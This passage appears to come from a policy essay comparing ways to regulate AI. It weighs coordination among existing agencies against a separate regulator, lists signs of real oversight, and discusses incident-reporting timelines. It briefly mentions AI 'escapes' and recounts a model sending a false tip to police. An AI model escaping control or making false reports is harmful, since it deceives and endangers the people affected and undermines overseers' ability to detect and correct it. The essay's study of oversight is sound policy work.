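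The calculation assumes that companies detect and report escapes equally well in both years. A new reporting law will probably raise the count at first, just as better police records raised the number of recorded thefts in Chicago. A fall in small escapes may also be poor evidence that a catastrophe is less likely, just as a fall in hand injuries is poor evidence that a gas explosion is less likely.

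Finally, there is often no earlier AI regulator to reform. A new body won't inherit outdated manuals like those of the American drilling bureau, but researchers will have no earlier inspection record to compare it with. Governments could partly solve this by publishing how many tests, reports and penalties there were in 2026, before most of the new laws take effect.

### The case for coordination and the case for a separate regulator

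The case for coordinating existing agencies is stronger than its critics allow. Consumer protection, criminal and national security agencies already have some authority over AI companies and can use it now. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that the Super Intelligence Force has to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet. Unless someone does this, a new agency might spend its first years fighting over jurisdiction. Creating an agency is also slow. The American drilling bureau, for example, still lacked basic procedures years after it opened.

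Supporters of a light structure can also argue that companies speak more openly to officials who aren't trying to punish them. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed, and of what engineers knew, is useful both to people who want to prevent the next incident and to a prosecutor. American aviation deals with this by having pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Pilots who report promptly get limited protection from penalties. A similar system for AI could let one body learn from incidents while another enforces the law. It would need exceptions for crimes and recklessness, so that companies couldn't avoid penalties for them by reporting them.

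The argument for a separate regulator is that it would protect safety when safety conflicts with other goals. Officials who must keep the United States ahead of China have a reason to approve a model that may be unsafe, and voluntary agreements are weakest when a company most wants to break them. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Super Intelligence Force has no durable strategy backed by Congress. The split of the offshore regulator supports her point, because an Interior Secretary could undo it without congressional approval.

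Public opinion now gives politicians a reason to support strict oversight. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. In the multitask model, that support means a high reward for safety, which should encourage even a body with two jobs to pursue it. A separate regulator would be more useful later, if the public loses interest and the two jobs compete.

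Independence alone is still a poor goal, as the failures before Three Mile Island and Upper Big Branch suggest. A separate AI regulator that companies could bar from inspecting their unreleased models would probably be worse than the current EU AI Office. Governments that can't create a new agency soon would do better to start with compulsory reporting, guaranteed access and enough money for expert staff, all of which they could give to an existing body.

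### Signs of change to look for by the end of 2028

The first dates come quickly. By early 2027 it should be clear whether the Accord's signatories have hired auditors, and whether Clayton's committee has recommended a legal duty to report incidents. Neither would prove that oversight has changed, because a company can hire an auditor and ignore the findings. These later signs would be harder to produce for show:

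| Sign | What would count | What would prove little |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests | Officials test a system at a time the company did not choose | A scheduled test of a version that the company selected |
| Delayed releases | A company postpones a model because a regulator found a fault or refused consent | A company postpones a model for its own reasons |
| Published adverse findings | A report names a serious fault in a leading domestic model | A report only on a foreign rival, or on general trends |
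| Penalties | A company pays a fine or obeys a binding order | Another warning or request for information |
| Verified data | Officials repeat a company's safety tests and publish differences | Officials confirm that the company filed its paperwork |

A low number of penalties could mean that companies are behaving well, so it needs to be read alongside other signs. If the EU AI Office finds few faults, that is reassuring if it ran unannounced tests, but not if it only read companies' answers. Delays can mislead too, since a regulator without enough staff can hold up a safe model.

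Reporting times may be the easiest measure to collect. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before the company noticed the incident. A 72-hour reporting deadline that starts at detection would have done little to shorten it, so regulators should record when each incident happened, when the company found it and when the company reported it.
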